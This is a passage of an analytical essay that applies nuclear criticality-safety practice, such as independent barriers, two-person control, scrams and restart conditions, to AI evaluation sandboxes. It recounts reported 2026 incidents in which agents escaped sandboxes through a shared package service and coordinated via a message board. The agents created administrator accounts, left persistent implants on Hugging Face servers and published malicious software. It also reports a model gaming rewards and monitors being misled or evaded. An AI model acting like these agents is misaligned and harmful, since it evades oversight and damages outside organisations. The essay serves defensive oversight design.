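The principle is stated in terms of changes, and a plant may need one, two or more controls to satisfy it. A thick-walled, narrow vessel that cannot credibly leak may be enough by itself. A narrow column that could leak needs a further safeguard, such as a tray underneath to hold spilled liquid in a safe shape, along with staff who would notice the spill.

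Two controls can also be too few if one error can defeat both or if one control can fail without anyone knowing. The NRC rejects a system that relies only on two operators taking separate samples, because it is hard to be sure that their errors would be independent. In the 1952 accident at Los Alamos, for example, two people had made the same computational error. The NRC also rejects a double-walled vessel with no way to detect a leak between the walls, because the inner wall could fail unnoticed and leave only the outer one for months.

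The guidance ranks passive equipment, such as a narrow vessel, above devices that have to detect a problem and act, and it ranks procedures that people have to remember last. A sandbox with no outside connection is passive, like the narrow vessel, while a firewall that inspects traffic is an active device.

Some plants have applied the principle too loosely. NRC's *NMSS-0021* reports that plants enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion counted an "unlikely event" as one of their two protections, though no specific control made it unlikely. An AI tester would make the same mistake by assuming that a model probably won't look for a way out and counting that as a barrier.

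### What a shared cause does to two barriers

Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail in one run out of 100, and an agent can reach the internet only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty update to both. This cause occurs in one run in 1,000 and disables both barriers every time. The remaining failures coincide by chance in about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, of runs. In total, both barriers fail in about 0.00108 of runs, or one in 925.

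| Barriers | Expected runs with an open route, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 10 |
| Two, with a shared cause in a tenth of failures | 108 |
| Three, fully independent | 0.1 |
| Three, with a shared cause in a tenth of failures | 100 |

If a tenth of the failures in two barriers come from a shared cause, both barriers fail and leave a route open about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third barrier of the same quality barely helps if the same cause defeats it too. Testers would gain more by removing the shared cause.

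A laboratory could easily reach 100,000 runs, since Anthropic's July review covered 141,006. At that scale, even two fully independent barriers would almost certainly both fail on the same run at least once.

An open route does not always lead to harm, because the agent may not use it. At the incident rate in Anthropic's July review, 108 runs with an open route would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing even one incident. At the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, about 23 of those runs would involve an action against outsiders. The same barriers could therefore be adequate for one test and far too weak for another.

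These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict how often a real sandbox will fail. Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in 100 for any of these barriers, and a list of known causes will leave some out. A 1970 accident at Windscale, in northwest England, was so hard to understand, even afterwards, that McLaughlin and colleagues consider it an excellent example of why calculating the probability of an accident in a specific process is impractical.

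### Protective parts that create a hazard

The Windscale plant, which recovered plutonium from scrap, had two limits that should have prevented criticality. Each batch contained about 300 grams of plutonium, roughly half the smallest amount that can go critical. Staff also diluted the solution to 6 or 7 grams per liter, too weak to go critical in any quantity.

A vacuum lifted each batch of plutonium solution into a transfer vessel, from which it drained through a trap, a bend of pipe about 7.6 meters deep. The trap kept liquid from flowing back and spreading contamination, but it also kept some organic solvent that had entered the transfer vessel from draining out. The solvent was lighter than the plutonium solution, so 7.6 meters of solution in one arm of the trap could hold back about 10.3 meters of solvent in the other. The solvent stayed in the vessel while batch after batch passed through.

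For several months, and perhaps as long as two years, each batch left some of its plutonium in the solvent. Occasional acid flushes probably removed some of it, so the vessel may have come close to criticality and moved away from it several times. By 24 August 1970, about 39 liters of solvent held some 2.15 kilograms of plutonium, at roughly eight times the concentration of a normal batch.

That day, a 50-liter batch poured into the vessel. While it was flowing, the stream of weak solution in the middle kept the contents subcritical. When the flow stopped, a mixed layer of solvent and solution remained for a few seconds before the liquids separated, and the contents went critical in that arrangement. The excursion lasted less than 10 seconds. Two people were in the plant, and the higher dose was about 2 rad.

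Every batch had met both limits, but the trap let plutonium from many batches collect in one place, where it exceeded the safe quantity and the safe concentration. A reviewer could easily miss this shared cause of failure because the trap was there to control contamination and did that well.

The 1951 accident at Los Alamos also began with a protective device. A team had finished measuring how close two pieces of uranium could safely be under water, and shut the experiment down. A pneumatic cylinder quickly lifted one piece to separate it from the other. That piece had been hanging lower, so the lift brought their centers level before it could separate them. The rush of water also swung the pieces closer together, and the assembly went past prompt criticality. Two slower shutdown systems, a falling cadmium screen and a drain for the water, had started at the same time as the cylinder but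 acted too late.

OpenAI's internal package service should also have made sandboxes safer, since the company used it partly so that they would not have to contact public websites directly. Instead, it became the agents' main way out. Messages from many separate runs also built up there, much as small contributions from many runs had built up in the solvent at Windscale.

A reviewer can look for this kind of problem by asking what a protective part might collect or connect, as well as what it stops. Asking this about the package service would have shown that it connected all the sandboxes to each other and to the internet.

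### The isolation measures of 2026

In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they were strengthening isolation, though OpenAI was still introducing some of its measures. The table gives no more detail than they published.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, apart from a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks | None by default in cyber evaluations |
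| Sandbox | Separate virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests |
| Network controls | One layer at the sandbox and an independent layer around the computing cluster | Computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default |
| Shared services | Isolated, restricted or replaced | Some retired, and the rest must verify each other's identity |
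| Checks | Regular automated testing, partly by OpenAI's own models | A check of the configuration before every evaluation, and escape attempts by the model beforehand |

Removing internet access is the most valuable measure against the kind of failure Anthropic had. The company admits it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct internet access in July, so banning direct connections would have changed nothing there. OpenAI's new rule against indirect access addresses the route the agents used.

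A check before each run catches connections left open by mistake. Such mistakes are common. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI notes that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and there may be no single reviewer who connects them.

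The timing of the checks matters as much as their quality. Suppose a mistake opens a firewall once in every 10,000 runs. If staff check before each run, at most one run takes place with the firewall open. If they check every 1,000 runs, each mistake leaves it open for about 500 runs on average, so about 5 percent of all runs take place with it open. This is why nuclear reviewers object to a double wall that nobody can inspect.

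Routine checks will not find flaws that nobody knows about, like those OpenAI's agents exploited. To look for such flaws, Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close human supervision, with no internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

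The escape test is useful because the model looking for a way out has the same abilities as the agent in the real evaluation. But it is also hazardous because it instructs a model to do what the sandbox is meant to prevent, so the second sandbox and the lack of a connection are essential. Anthropic recommends testing at length because a failed attempt is weak reassurance if the evaluation will give the agent thousands more chances.

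Hardening a shared service is the least convincing measure, because agents must still be able to reach it. OpenAI had already blocked one flaw in its package service before agents found another. The new cached web service could become a weak point too. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research published files on Hugging Face and set up a relay there through an earlier web service meant to control their access. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion. High-risk tests should now receive only stored content, because OpenAI allows live fetching only for other work, case by case. Giving each sandbox its own read-only copy of the files it needs is safer where possible, because it leaves no service to attack.

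### Which barriers stay independent

OpenAI writes that agents facing several independent controls must get past all of them simultaneously. In nuclear safety, two failures are "concurrent" if the first persists until the second occurs. This meaning is more realistic for agents, because the first barrier may stay open while an agent works on the second.

In the earlier example, two independent barriers left a route open in 10 of 100,000 runs. Agents at OpenAI and AISI reused what earlier runs had left behind. If agents in the example could likewise reuse every flaw found in earlier runs, both barriers would have failed after about 200 runs, and a route would be open in nearly all the rest.

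Testers can interrupt this by destroying each sandbox after its run and giving agents nowhere to store messages for others. They also have to repair any flaw they discover before starting another run. Copies of the same model may still find the same flaw on their own, so the runs aren't fully independent, but each copy has to start from the beginning.

Whether two barriers are independent also depends on what they share. The pairs below are illustrations, and no company has published a list like this.

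| Pair of barriers | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| A sandbox and a firewall that both let traffic through to the same service | A flaw in that service |
| Two firewalls under the same administrator account | Theft of that account's credentials |
| A firewall and a check that only reads its settings | A fault that does not appear in the settings |
| An instruction to stay inside and the model's own restraint | A model that decides the outside world is part of the exercise |
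| A sandbox with no outside connection and a firewall that different staff manage on separate equipment | An exception that someone approves for both |

The last pair is the strongest, because an agent would have to find two unrelated flaws and could not use one set of stolen credentials for both. People could still defeat it by approving the same exception twice. OpenAI's two network layers may come close to this, but its published description does not specify whether they share software or administrator accounts. OpenAI also plans controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, which would make a single break-in less useful.

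Independence is harder to arrange when another organization runs the test. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The July incidents took place on outside testers' equipment, where stronger defenses around Anthropic's own computers made no difference.

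Anthropic has now asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new practices. In nuclear terms, this is an administrative control, which works only as long as people carry it out. Because the model usually runs on the developer's servers, a developer could add an engineered control. Before each run, a small program in the tester's sandbox could try to reach several outside addresses, and the developer's servers could start the model only if every attempt failed. A run could then start with an open connection only if both the tester's staff and the developer's software failed to detect it. The program would count as a second barrier only if the developer wrote and maintained it without relying on the tester's description of the network.

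## Two-person rules and the power to refuse

Two people can share a mistake just as two firewalls can share a fault, so a second person does not always add a barrier. "Two-person rule" can refer to three different arrangements:

- Companion: someone else is present and can call for help.
- Checker: a second qualified person follows each step and can object.
- Two-person control: neither person can carry out the act alone, for example because a store has two locks and each person holds one key.

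### What the nuclear rules require

*Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* (Geer, Koontz and colleagues, 1969) reprints the 1967 edition of ANSI/ANS-1, which required at least two people to be present during a critical experiment. That clause set no condition on what the second person knew or did. Other clauses required everyone who expected to take part to review the plan beforehand, and required the team to suspend the experiment if any participant doubted the safety of a step, until it had resolved the doubt. Los Alamos also required each crew to have an experienced chief and at least one other competent person.

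These rules made it harder to proceed than to stop. In the 2000 edition, the American Nuclear Society tells managers to assign responsibility for safe operation "unambiguously and singularly", so that everyone knows who is in charge. Under the 1967 wording, the person in charge could proceed only if the others had no unresolved doubts, and any one of them could stop the work.

The rule for nuclear weapons is much stricter. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), no one may have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone. Each member of a two-person team must hold a reliability certification, have permission to enter the area, understand the task, and know the safety and security rules. Each must also be in a position to detect and respond to a wrong act. For the most vulnerable configurations, both people are responsible for the work and must watch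 every operation. Someone reads each step aloud, and the team performs it before recording it as complete.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) counts it as a violation if a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. By that standard, an AI laboratory would be in violation if one administrator could open a sandbox to the internet alone, even if nobody ever had.

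Weapons rules are this strict partly because they guard against sabotage as well as error. AI testers also have reason to guard against sabotage, because an agent that steals an administrator's credentials can do anything the administrator can do alone. Agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the package service. If a change to the network needs approval from two people on separate devices, one stolen account is not enough to make the change.

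### Testing the rules against the accidents

The table gives a judgment of what each arrangement did, or might have done, in five accidents.

| Accident | Companion | Checker | Two-person control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | A guard was present and made no difference | Might have objected to starting that night | Would have kept Daghlian from starting alone |
| Los Alamos, 1946 | Seven people were present and made no difference | Might have objected to the screwdriver | Little help, because Slotin's colleagues trusted him |
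| Mayak, December 1968 | Made no difference | Objected, but could not enforce the objection | Might have kept the shift supervisor out |
| Sarov, 1997 | Could only have called for help | Might have found the wrong diameter | Would have kept Zakharov from starting alone |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | Three workers were present and made no difference | Would have needed to understand criticality | No help if both people were equally uninformed |

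A ban on solo work does not stop someone who ignores it, as Zakharov did. A store of fissile material with two locks, opened by different people, would have been more reliable, because Daghlian and Zakharov would each have had to find a colleague before starting. But the colleague might not have made the experiment safe. At Sarov, the diameter in Zakharov's notes was wrong but plausible, and several people had already missed it. A colleague would have had to check the original logbook to find the error.

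Slotin's demonstration shows how two-person control can fail even when everyone follows the rule. Schreiber could have refused to let him use the plutonium cores but did not. If the cores had been behind two locks, two people who trusted Slotin would probably have opened them.

Nobody had asked the people around Slotin to judge the procedure. In the report that Malenfant reprints, Schreiber made two recommendations that would have corrected this. Several people would receive each plan in advance, and any one of them could veto it. Each new assembly would also have observers whose job was to stop anything they considered hazardous.

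At Tokaimura, people outside the crew had approved its shortcuts, but the safety division had not. More signatures from people who did not understand criticality would not have helped.

The third burst at Mayak is the best evidence for using two-person control rather than a checker. The radiation control supervisor refused to let the shift supervisor go farther but could not stop him. A door that needed both men's keys might have kept him out.

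Even a competent crew misses some errors. Geer and colleagues count eight accidental excursions at their remote site in an estimated 60,000 to 70,000 startups, or about one in 8,000. The count does not show how many other errors a second crew member caught.

### What a second person needs

The accidents suggest that a second person needs knowledge, independence, a clear view and the authority to stop the work.

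The knowledge has to cover the particular system. A network engineer can tell whether a sandbox is connected to the internet but may not know what a new model could do with the connection. The Air Force does not let two people with only interim certification form a team. An AI laboratory could similarly refuse to pair two people who are new to a test environment.

A check is independent if the checker reaches a conclusion without relying on the tester's. Suppose a tester misconfigures one sandbox in 100. A checker who tests each sandbox from scratch and misses a tenth of the errors would leave one in 1,000 misconfigured, while a checker who reads the tester's completed form and misses half would leave one in 200.

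But too much independence can make an overseer less useful. Los Alamos once used a "Safety Man" who had no responsibility for the experiment's other aims, and Geer and colleagues report that the laboratory came to regard his contribution as marginal. Malenfant would keep oversight staff out of the room unless they had at least as much experience as the operators. The best candidate is therefore probably someone who runs similar tests but has no stake in the schedule or result of this one.

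A second person also has to see what is happening. At Chelyabinsk-70, the junior specialist was guiding the reflector with both hands, and in 1946 Schreiber only glanced over occasionally. The Air Force does not let the person controlling entry to a restricted zone serve as the partner of someone inside it. An approver who sees only a written request for an evaluation is in much the same position as the person controlling entry, and needs access to the actual settings and the results of a connection test.

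A refusal should be an explicit "no" that also prevents the act. At Wood River Junction, the supervisor told the operator that washing the solvent was unnecessary, and the operator did it anyway. The 1967 standard did not specify who decides that a doubt has been resolved. If the person in charge can decide this alone, they can override a junior colleague's veto. Malenfant proposes that work proceed only if all the operators agree, and that an independent review settle any disagreement. He makes an exception for emergencies, when the senior operator takes charge.

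The second person's silence should not count as agreement. Reading each step aloud, as weapons teams do, gives that person a regular chance to object. A laboratory could also require a spoken or written "yes" before each hazardous act.

### Which acts need two approvals

Two approvals make sense when one person's mistake could harm outsiders before anything else catches it. Few acts in an evaluation meet that description.

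| Act | What the second approver should establish |
|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | The test can't answer its question with them on, and the sandbox is safe without them |
| Opening a network path | The result could change a decision, and staff can detect and halt misuse |
| Changing the prompt, tools, targets or shared services | The isolation test still passes, and a known solution still works |
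| Restarting after an alert | Staff know what happened and have closed the route that agents used |

One person should be able to stop a run, close a connection or restore a safeguard without asking anyone. A mistaken stop wastes some time, but waiting for a second approval could let an intrusion continue. The Air Force likewise allows exceptions to its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon.

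Software should enforce the approvals where it can, because a written policy relies on each employee to remember it. Anthropic is building controls on its internal systems to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company now requires. Those controls would also enforce a two-person rule if every exception needed a second person's approval.

The value of a second approval in 2026 would have depended on who gave it. At AISI, two members of the same team might both have accepted open internet access as common practice. Someone from outside the team would have been more likely to ask whether it was still acceptable with Mythos 5. A second signature on OpenAI's 7 July restart would have helped only if the signer had known about the message board or had asked whether the sandboxes could still reach the internet indirectly.

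In Anthropic's cases, a rule about opening connections might never have applied, because neither company had knowingly opened one. Requiring approval only for changes misses any fault that was there from the start. Two people therefore need to approve the actual state of the network before the first run. Until staff have determined the condition of a weapon and its safety features, the Department of Energy requires them to show that outside sources of energy can't cause an accident. AI testers could likewise treat every sandbox as connected to the internet until someone has shown that it isn't.

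### The handover between a laboratory and a test builder

When one organization supplies the model and another builds the test, each may assume the other has checked the network. Sandia's criticality course teaches that trying to control safety from a distance encourages the attitude that "someone else is responsible." Geer and colleagues gave a similar warning in 1969.

Adding a second organization can even make it more likely that no one checks a test environment. Suppose a laboratory working alone would check 95 of every 100 environments. With a partner to rely on, each organization would check only 70. If they skip checks independently, an average of nine environments in every 100 would go unchecked, compared with five when the laboratory works alone.

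Anthropic's new practices for outside testers call for verifying the configuration before every evaluation, but they do not describe a separate check by Anthropic itself. A handover with two real checks could look like this:

| Item | Test builder | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Lists every address the sandbox can reach | Tries to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox |
| Targets | Lists the machines and searches for real organizations with the same names | Repeats the search and compares the list with the prompt |
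| Task | Runs a known solution | Runs it again in the delivered environment |
| Shutdown | Names someone who can switch off the sandbox | Names someone who can cut off the model, and tests both contacts |

Each side should record what it found before it sees the other's results. A record such as "five outside addresses tried, none reached" is more useful than a ticked box because it shows what the person did. If the two records disagree, the run should not start.

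The contract should still name one person responsible for the whole environment. The natural choice is someone at the laboratory, since the laboratory can withhold the model until both checks are complete. The builder knows the environment better, though, so the laboratory needs someone skilled enough to question the builder's answers. A small laboratory without such a person could hire a third organization, but would have to make sure it ran its own tests rather than just reading the builder's report.

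### Automated monitors as the second check

Software can watch every action an agent takes over a 30-hour run, which no person can do. Anthropic now uses a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a human. Testers can give such a monitor a written scope that sets out what the agent may do.

Its independence is less certain. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its surroundings. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation is like a checker who reads only the experimenter's notes. That monitor also reviewed transcripts after the fact, so it could not have stopped the run even if it had detected the danger.

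Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, and a future agent may behave differently. If a sandbox should have no outside connections, a simpler and more independent check can end the run whenever traffic leaves it, regardless of what the agent believes. This check can't judge whether permitted traffic is harmful, so tests with internet access still need a monitor that can interpret the agent's actions.

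An automated monitor can therefore serve as a second check on the agent, and testers should let it stop a run without human approval. The monitor should not be one of the two approvers when staff want to remove a safeguard or restart after an alert, because those decisions depend on facts that may not be in its records, such as what another team noticed or an outside company reported. Software can still review the proposal as an additional check, as Anthropic does with changes to its infrastructure code.

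### When approval becomes routine

Approving every run would take a lot of time. If two people had each spent one minute on each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, the work would have taken 4,700 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. A minute would have been too short to check much. If those runs had used 500 different configurations, two people could have each spent half an hour on every configuration in 500 hours total.

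This works only if the configuration stays the same between runs. The Air Force can't constantly watch all its equipment, so two-person teams fit seals that show whether anyone has opened it. Software can do something similar by computing a short code that changes if anyone edits the approved files, and blocking the model from starting if the code no longer matches. The code would not reveal a change in a firewall or service outside those files, so the software would also have to repeat the connection test before each run.

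Alerts can overwhelm people too. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of runs. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each of the six runs in which an incident occurred. A reviewer who had dismissed the last 200 alerts would find it easy to dismiss the next. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags on training environments after reviewers wrongly dismissed some. Requiring two people to dismiss every alert would double the work and probably make each reviewer less attentive. It would be better to require a second person only for alerts about traffic outside the sandbox or actions against an unlisted target.

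Schreiber thought that anyone who stopped being nervous about critical assemblies should move to another job. Los Alamos did not follow this advice in the long run. By 1969, only five of the roughly 20 group members who performed critical experiments had been there for less than ten years. If experienced people had moved on, the laboratory would have lost the knowledge that made them useful checkers. Rotating approvers among several test teams is a reasonable compromise, since they keep their skills but review plans they know less well.

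A laboratory can also measure whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty plan, such as one with an undeclared network connection, and canceling it before any run begins. An approver who signs half of these plans provides much less protection than the procedure depends on. Even an approver who catches ten out of ten could still be missing as many as about a quarter of such plans, at 95 percent confidence.

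## Stopping, restarting and reporting

Careful approvers will still pass some faulty tests, so a laboratory has to be able to stop a test, find out what happened before resuming, and tell the people affected. Nuclear facilities have two tools for the first moments of an accident. A scram shuts down the reaction by changing the assembly, for example by dropping part of the reflector. A criticality alarm warns people to get out, without changing the equipment.

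### What a scram and an alarm can do

A scram can prevent an excursion if it acts while the reaction is still growing slowly on delayed neutrons. Once an assembly passes prompt criticality, a scram can only cut short whatever follows the first burst.

An alarm cannot prevent the first burst either, because it responds to radiation the reaction has already produced. The alarm's value depends on how much of the reaction is still to come. The table uses estimates by McLaughlin and colleagues, in units of 10¹⁷ fissions.

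| Accident | First burst | Total | Share after the first burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge, June 1958 | 0.1 | 13 | 99 percent |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | 0.5 | 25 | 98 percent |
| Mayak, December 1968 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 77 percent |
| Wood River Junction, 1964 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 23 percent |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

The dose that evacuation saves differs from these shares. The person closest to the vessel may receive a fatal dose in the first burst, as the operator at Wood River Junction did, so evacuation does more for everyone else. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, everyone left the building when the alarm sounded, and eight more bursts followed over about ten hours. Four people who had been standing 10 meters from the vessel received only 6 to 17 rad.

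### Returning after an evacuation

McLaughlin and colleagues advise that, except perhaps to save a life, nobody should go back in until specialists understand how the accident is developing and someone has approved the specific actions to take. The shift supervisor at Mayak in 1968 died after going back without an approved plan. A vessel that seems quiet may only be between bursts, and a person who approaches it can set off another by reflecting neutrons or disturbing the liquid. The alarm may not warn of a new burst because it may still be sounding from the first, as it was when the second burst occurred at Wood River Junction with two men inside.

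Staff at Mayak had handled a return much better in December 1965, after an operator unknowingly overloaded a vessel with uranium. Everyone evacuated, and staff monitored the vessel with instruments they could read from a building 50 meters away, which showed further bursts about 15 to 20 minutes apart. The response team decided against draining the vessel because someone would have had to spend too long working the valves by hand.

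After a briefing, two experienced operators went in separately, one for at most 30 seconds and the other for at most 60, to open a way into the vessel. The team then stopped because radiation was rising again. After the eleventh burst had faded, an engineer went in for about 20 seconds and dropped in a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbed neutrons and ended the reaction. None of the three received more than 0.3 rem.

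Even a planned intervention can go wrong. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1963, staff poured a cadmium solution into a vessel that they thought held mostly water-based solution. It held organic solvent, which did not mix with the cadmium solution. When they began to siphon the liquid out, they set off a sixteenth burst. The instruments therefore have to stay on until the work is finished.

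AI testers face a similar decision when they restart a test, but they can't evacuate the outside organizations an agent might reach. The closest substitute is to warn those organizations early so they can replace stolen credentials and look for intruders.

### Response times in the 2026 cases

The table adds dates from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI to those already given for Google. It includes only automated alerts, so it leaves out what an OpenAI team noticed in late May. Meta is not included because it has not published enough dates.

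| Case | First unsanctioned access | First alert | Stop | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early misuse of the package service | 26 May | 27 June | 5 July, when staff took the service offline | 26 August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 8 July | 19 July | 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | None, found by a review on 24 July | 23 July, when the company halted all cyber tests | 30 July |
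| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | None, found in August | The run used up its budget | 9 September |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | 4 August |
| Google | May | Not published | The model stopped itself | 18 September |

In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents had internet access for about eleven and a half days before the alert, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after it. AISI's staff needed an hour to stop activity that had gone on for three days. In both cases, faster detection would have helped far more than a faster response.

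In the earlier misuse at OpenAI, by contrast, agents kept working for eight days after an alert that staff had investigated, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

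The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, responders knew that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for a pause. However, the alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning. The rule should apply to alerts from both sources.

The rule's main weakness is the word "false", because a responder during a hacking test could decide that the agent was supposed to attempt the intrusion and dismiss the alert. A clearer rule would require responders to treat any traffic outside the listed targets as a real incident until someone proves otherwise.

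Together, the two time limits could allow an hour of activity before a pause. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough on 8 July, when agents reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face. It would have been too late on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data and the company's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published malicious software that was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it in that time.

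OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short, unspecified period. This is sound because a missed page then leads to a safe state, which is also why Los Alamos relied on gravity. Staff should test the automatic stop regularly by leaving a practice page unanswered.

Stopping the agents may not stop everything they have started. By 12 July, OpenAI's agents had installed a program on some Hugging Face servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. On 20 July, responders cleaning up OpenAI's own systems removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

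Staff also had trouble finding every copy of the models. By 23 July, they had reported that all work involving the internal research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. A laboratory needs an up-to-date list of where each model is running before it can rely on an order to stop them all.

### Anthropic's live blocking

Under OpenAI's rule, an agent may still be acting while people decide what to do. Anthropic's live monitor doesn't wait for a human decision. If it detects an agent aggressively probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action and ends the task. This resembles a scram that takes effect before prompt criticality, when it can still prevent the first burst.

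Ending the task is an important part of the design, because an agent that gets thousands of attempts may eventually find an action that the monitor doesn't block. Anthropic also tested a monitor from its coding product, which blocks individual actions but lets the agent continue. In limited replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model often responded to a block by trying a slightly different version of the same action.

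Live blocking can distort the measurement, however. The most capable agents may also be the most likely to probe their surroundings and get blocked, so testers who score every blocked run as a failure could underestimate what the model can do. Testers should report blocked runs separately and have someone read the transcripts.

If monitors are used during training, a model might learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the monitored behavior. Anthropic modified the version of its monitor that it uses in training to reduce that incentive. Keeping some monitors out of training would be safer still, because testers could use them to check whether a model has learned to hide from the others.

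### Weighing false alarms against late stops

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how much work it stops. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 agents at once for 12 hours each, and its monitor wrongly flags ten of them. Pausing only the flagged agent for 30 minutes after each alarm would lose five of the 12,000 agent-hours, while pausing all 1,000 agents each time would lose 5,000, or 42 percent.

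In 1965, Mayak had a graded response that would suit this problem. An operator who heard a single alarm left the room and went to the control room to find out why. When more distant alarms also sounded, everyone evacuated.

An AI laboratory could automatically pause any agent that its monitor flags. It would pause all agents if it found evidence of a shared problem, such as messages between agents or an unexpected administrator account. The evidence on 27 June would have met that standard, since agents were already communicating through a shared service. Staff could then use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume the paused agents.

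Unnecessary stops can also do harm if staff learn to ignore later ones. McLaughlin and colleagues found that no accident in a shielded facility gave anyone a dose above current occupational limits, and they suggested reconsidering whether such facilities need to evacuate. Similarly, the response to a problem could be slower in a test on a sealed network with no shared services than in one connected to the internet.

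### Conditions for restarting a test

Nuclear plants have often restarted quickly after criticality accidents. McLaughlin and colleagues observed that the length of a closure seemed to depend more on administrative considerations than on the severity of the accident. After the January 1963 accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine, the process was out of use for no more than 12 hours. The immediate cause was that someone had recorded a uranium figure as a tenth of its true value, but the accident also required a vessel wide enough to go critical. Ten months later, the combine had another accident in a wide vessel, with a different immediate cause. It replaced many of its vessels the following year.

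After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI did not let even its lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically. It now reviews each type of work separately and is clarifying who has authority to approve a restart. Anthropic has resumed most of its training but is keeping some high-risk environments closed until someone reviews them by hand.

Neither company has published a full set of conditions. The conditions below are inferred from the nuclear and AI accidents and do not come from an existing standard.

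| Before restarting | Reason |
|---|---|
| Staff can trace the activity to its first sign, and a reviewer from outside the team accepts the explanation | The alert may come weeks after the problem began |
| Staff have closed the route, and the model that found it has failed to reopen it on a sealed copy of the network | A few failed connection attempts prove little |
| Staff have removed everything the agents left behind and replaced any credentials they could have read | On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model used keys that earlier agents had left to regain administrator access |
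| Staff have checked whether the model learned the behavior in training | Repairing the network does not change the model |
| The monitor stops a replay of the accident | Otherwise the same activity could go unnoticed again |
| The affected organizations know and have shared what they found | Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI connect the two investigations |

The first new batch should also be small enough for staff to examine before they start another. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met the first condition because the leaders in charge did not know about the message board.

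When a model has learned an unwanted behavior, developers can sometimes return to an earlier version. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after it began gaming its rewards. The company changed the training environments and resumed from a version saved before the behavior appeared. Discarding the training was expensive, but changing the environments alone might have left the behavior in the model.

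Investigators may also need an AI model whose safety filters don't block their work. According to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, safety filters on leading models blocked Hugging Face's security team from using them to analyze the attack, so the team had to run an openly available model on its own machines. Laboratories and companies could arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

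### Accident reviews from 1967 to 2000

Nuclear specialists have published accounts of their accidents in collections that others could correct and extend. William Stratton, who wrote the 1967 review, belonged to the group that ran critical experiments at Los Alamos. His former colleague David Smith revised it in 1989. By then, the laboratory had moved criticality safety from the experiments group to a new group, which Smith had been the first to lead.

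American and Russian specialists began working together in the early 1990s, and the joint edition took nearly eight years. Safety staff from the four Russian sites that had had process accidents took part, as did the institute that oversees their safety. The new edition expanded the accounts of American and British accidents and corrected some technical details. It also added a 1953 accident at Mayak, 47 years after it happened.

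The 2026 disclosures came much faster. AISI published its account a week after its alert, and Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the incidents. Other testers could therefore check their own systems while the problem was still current. But the speed made the explanations less reliable, and Anthropic revised its own within six weeks. A laboratory could avoid some of this trouble by publishing the confirmed events first and its explanation in a later edition.

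AI testers do not yet have a collection of incidents that describes each one in the same way. McLaughlin and colleagues list the material, volume and estimated number of fissions for each process accident, so readers can compare them. A similar collection for AI could list the number of runs, the dates of first access and first alert, the safeguards in use and how investigators searched for other incidents.

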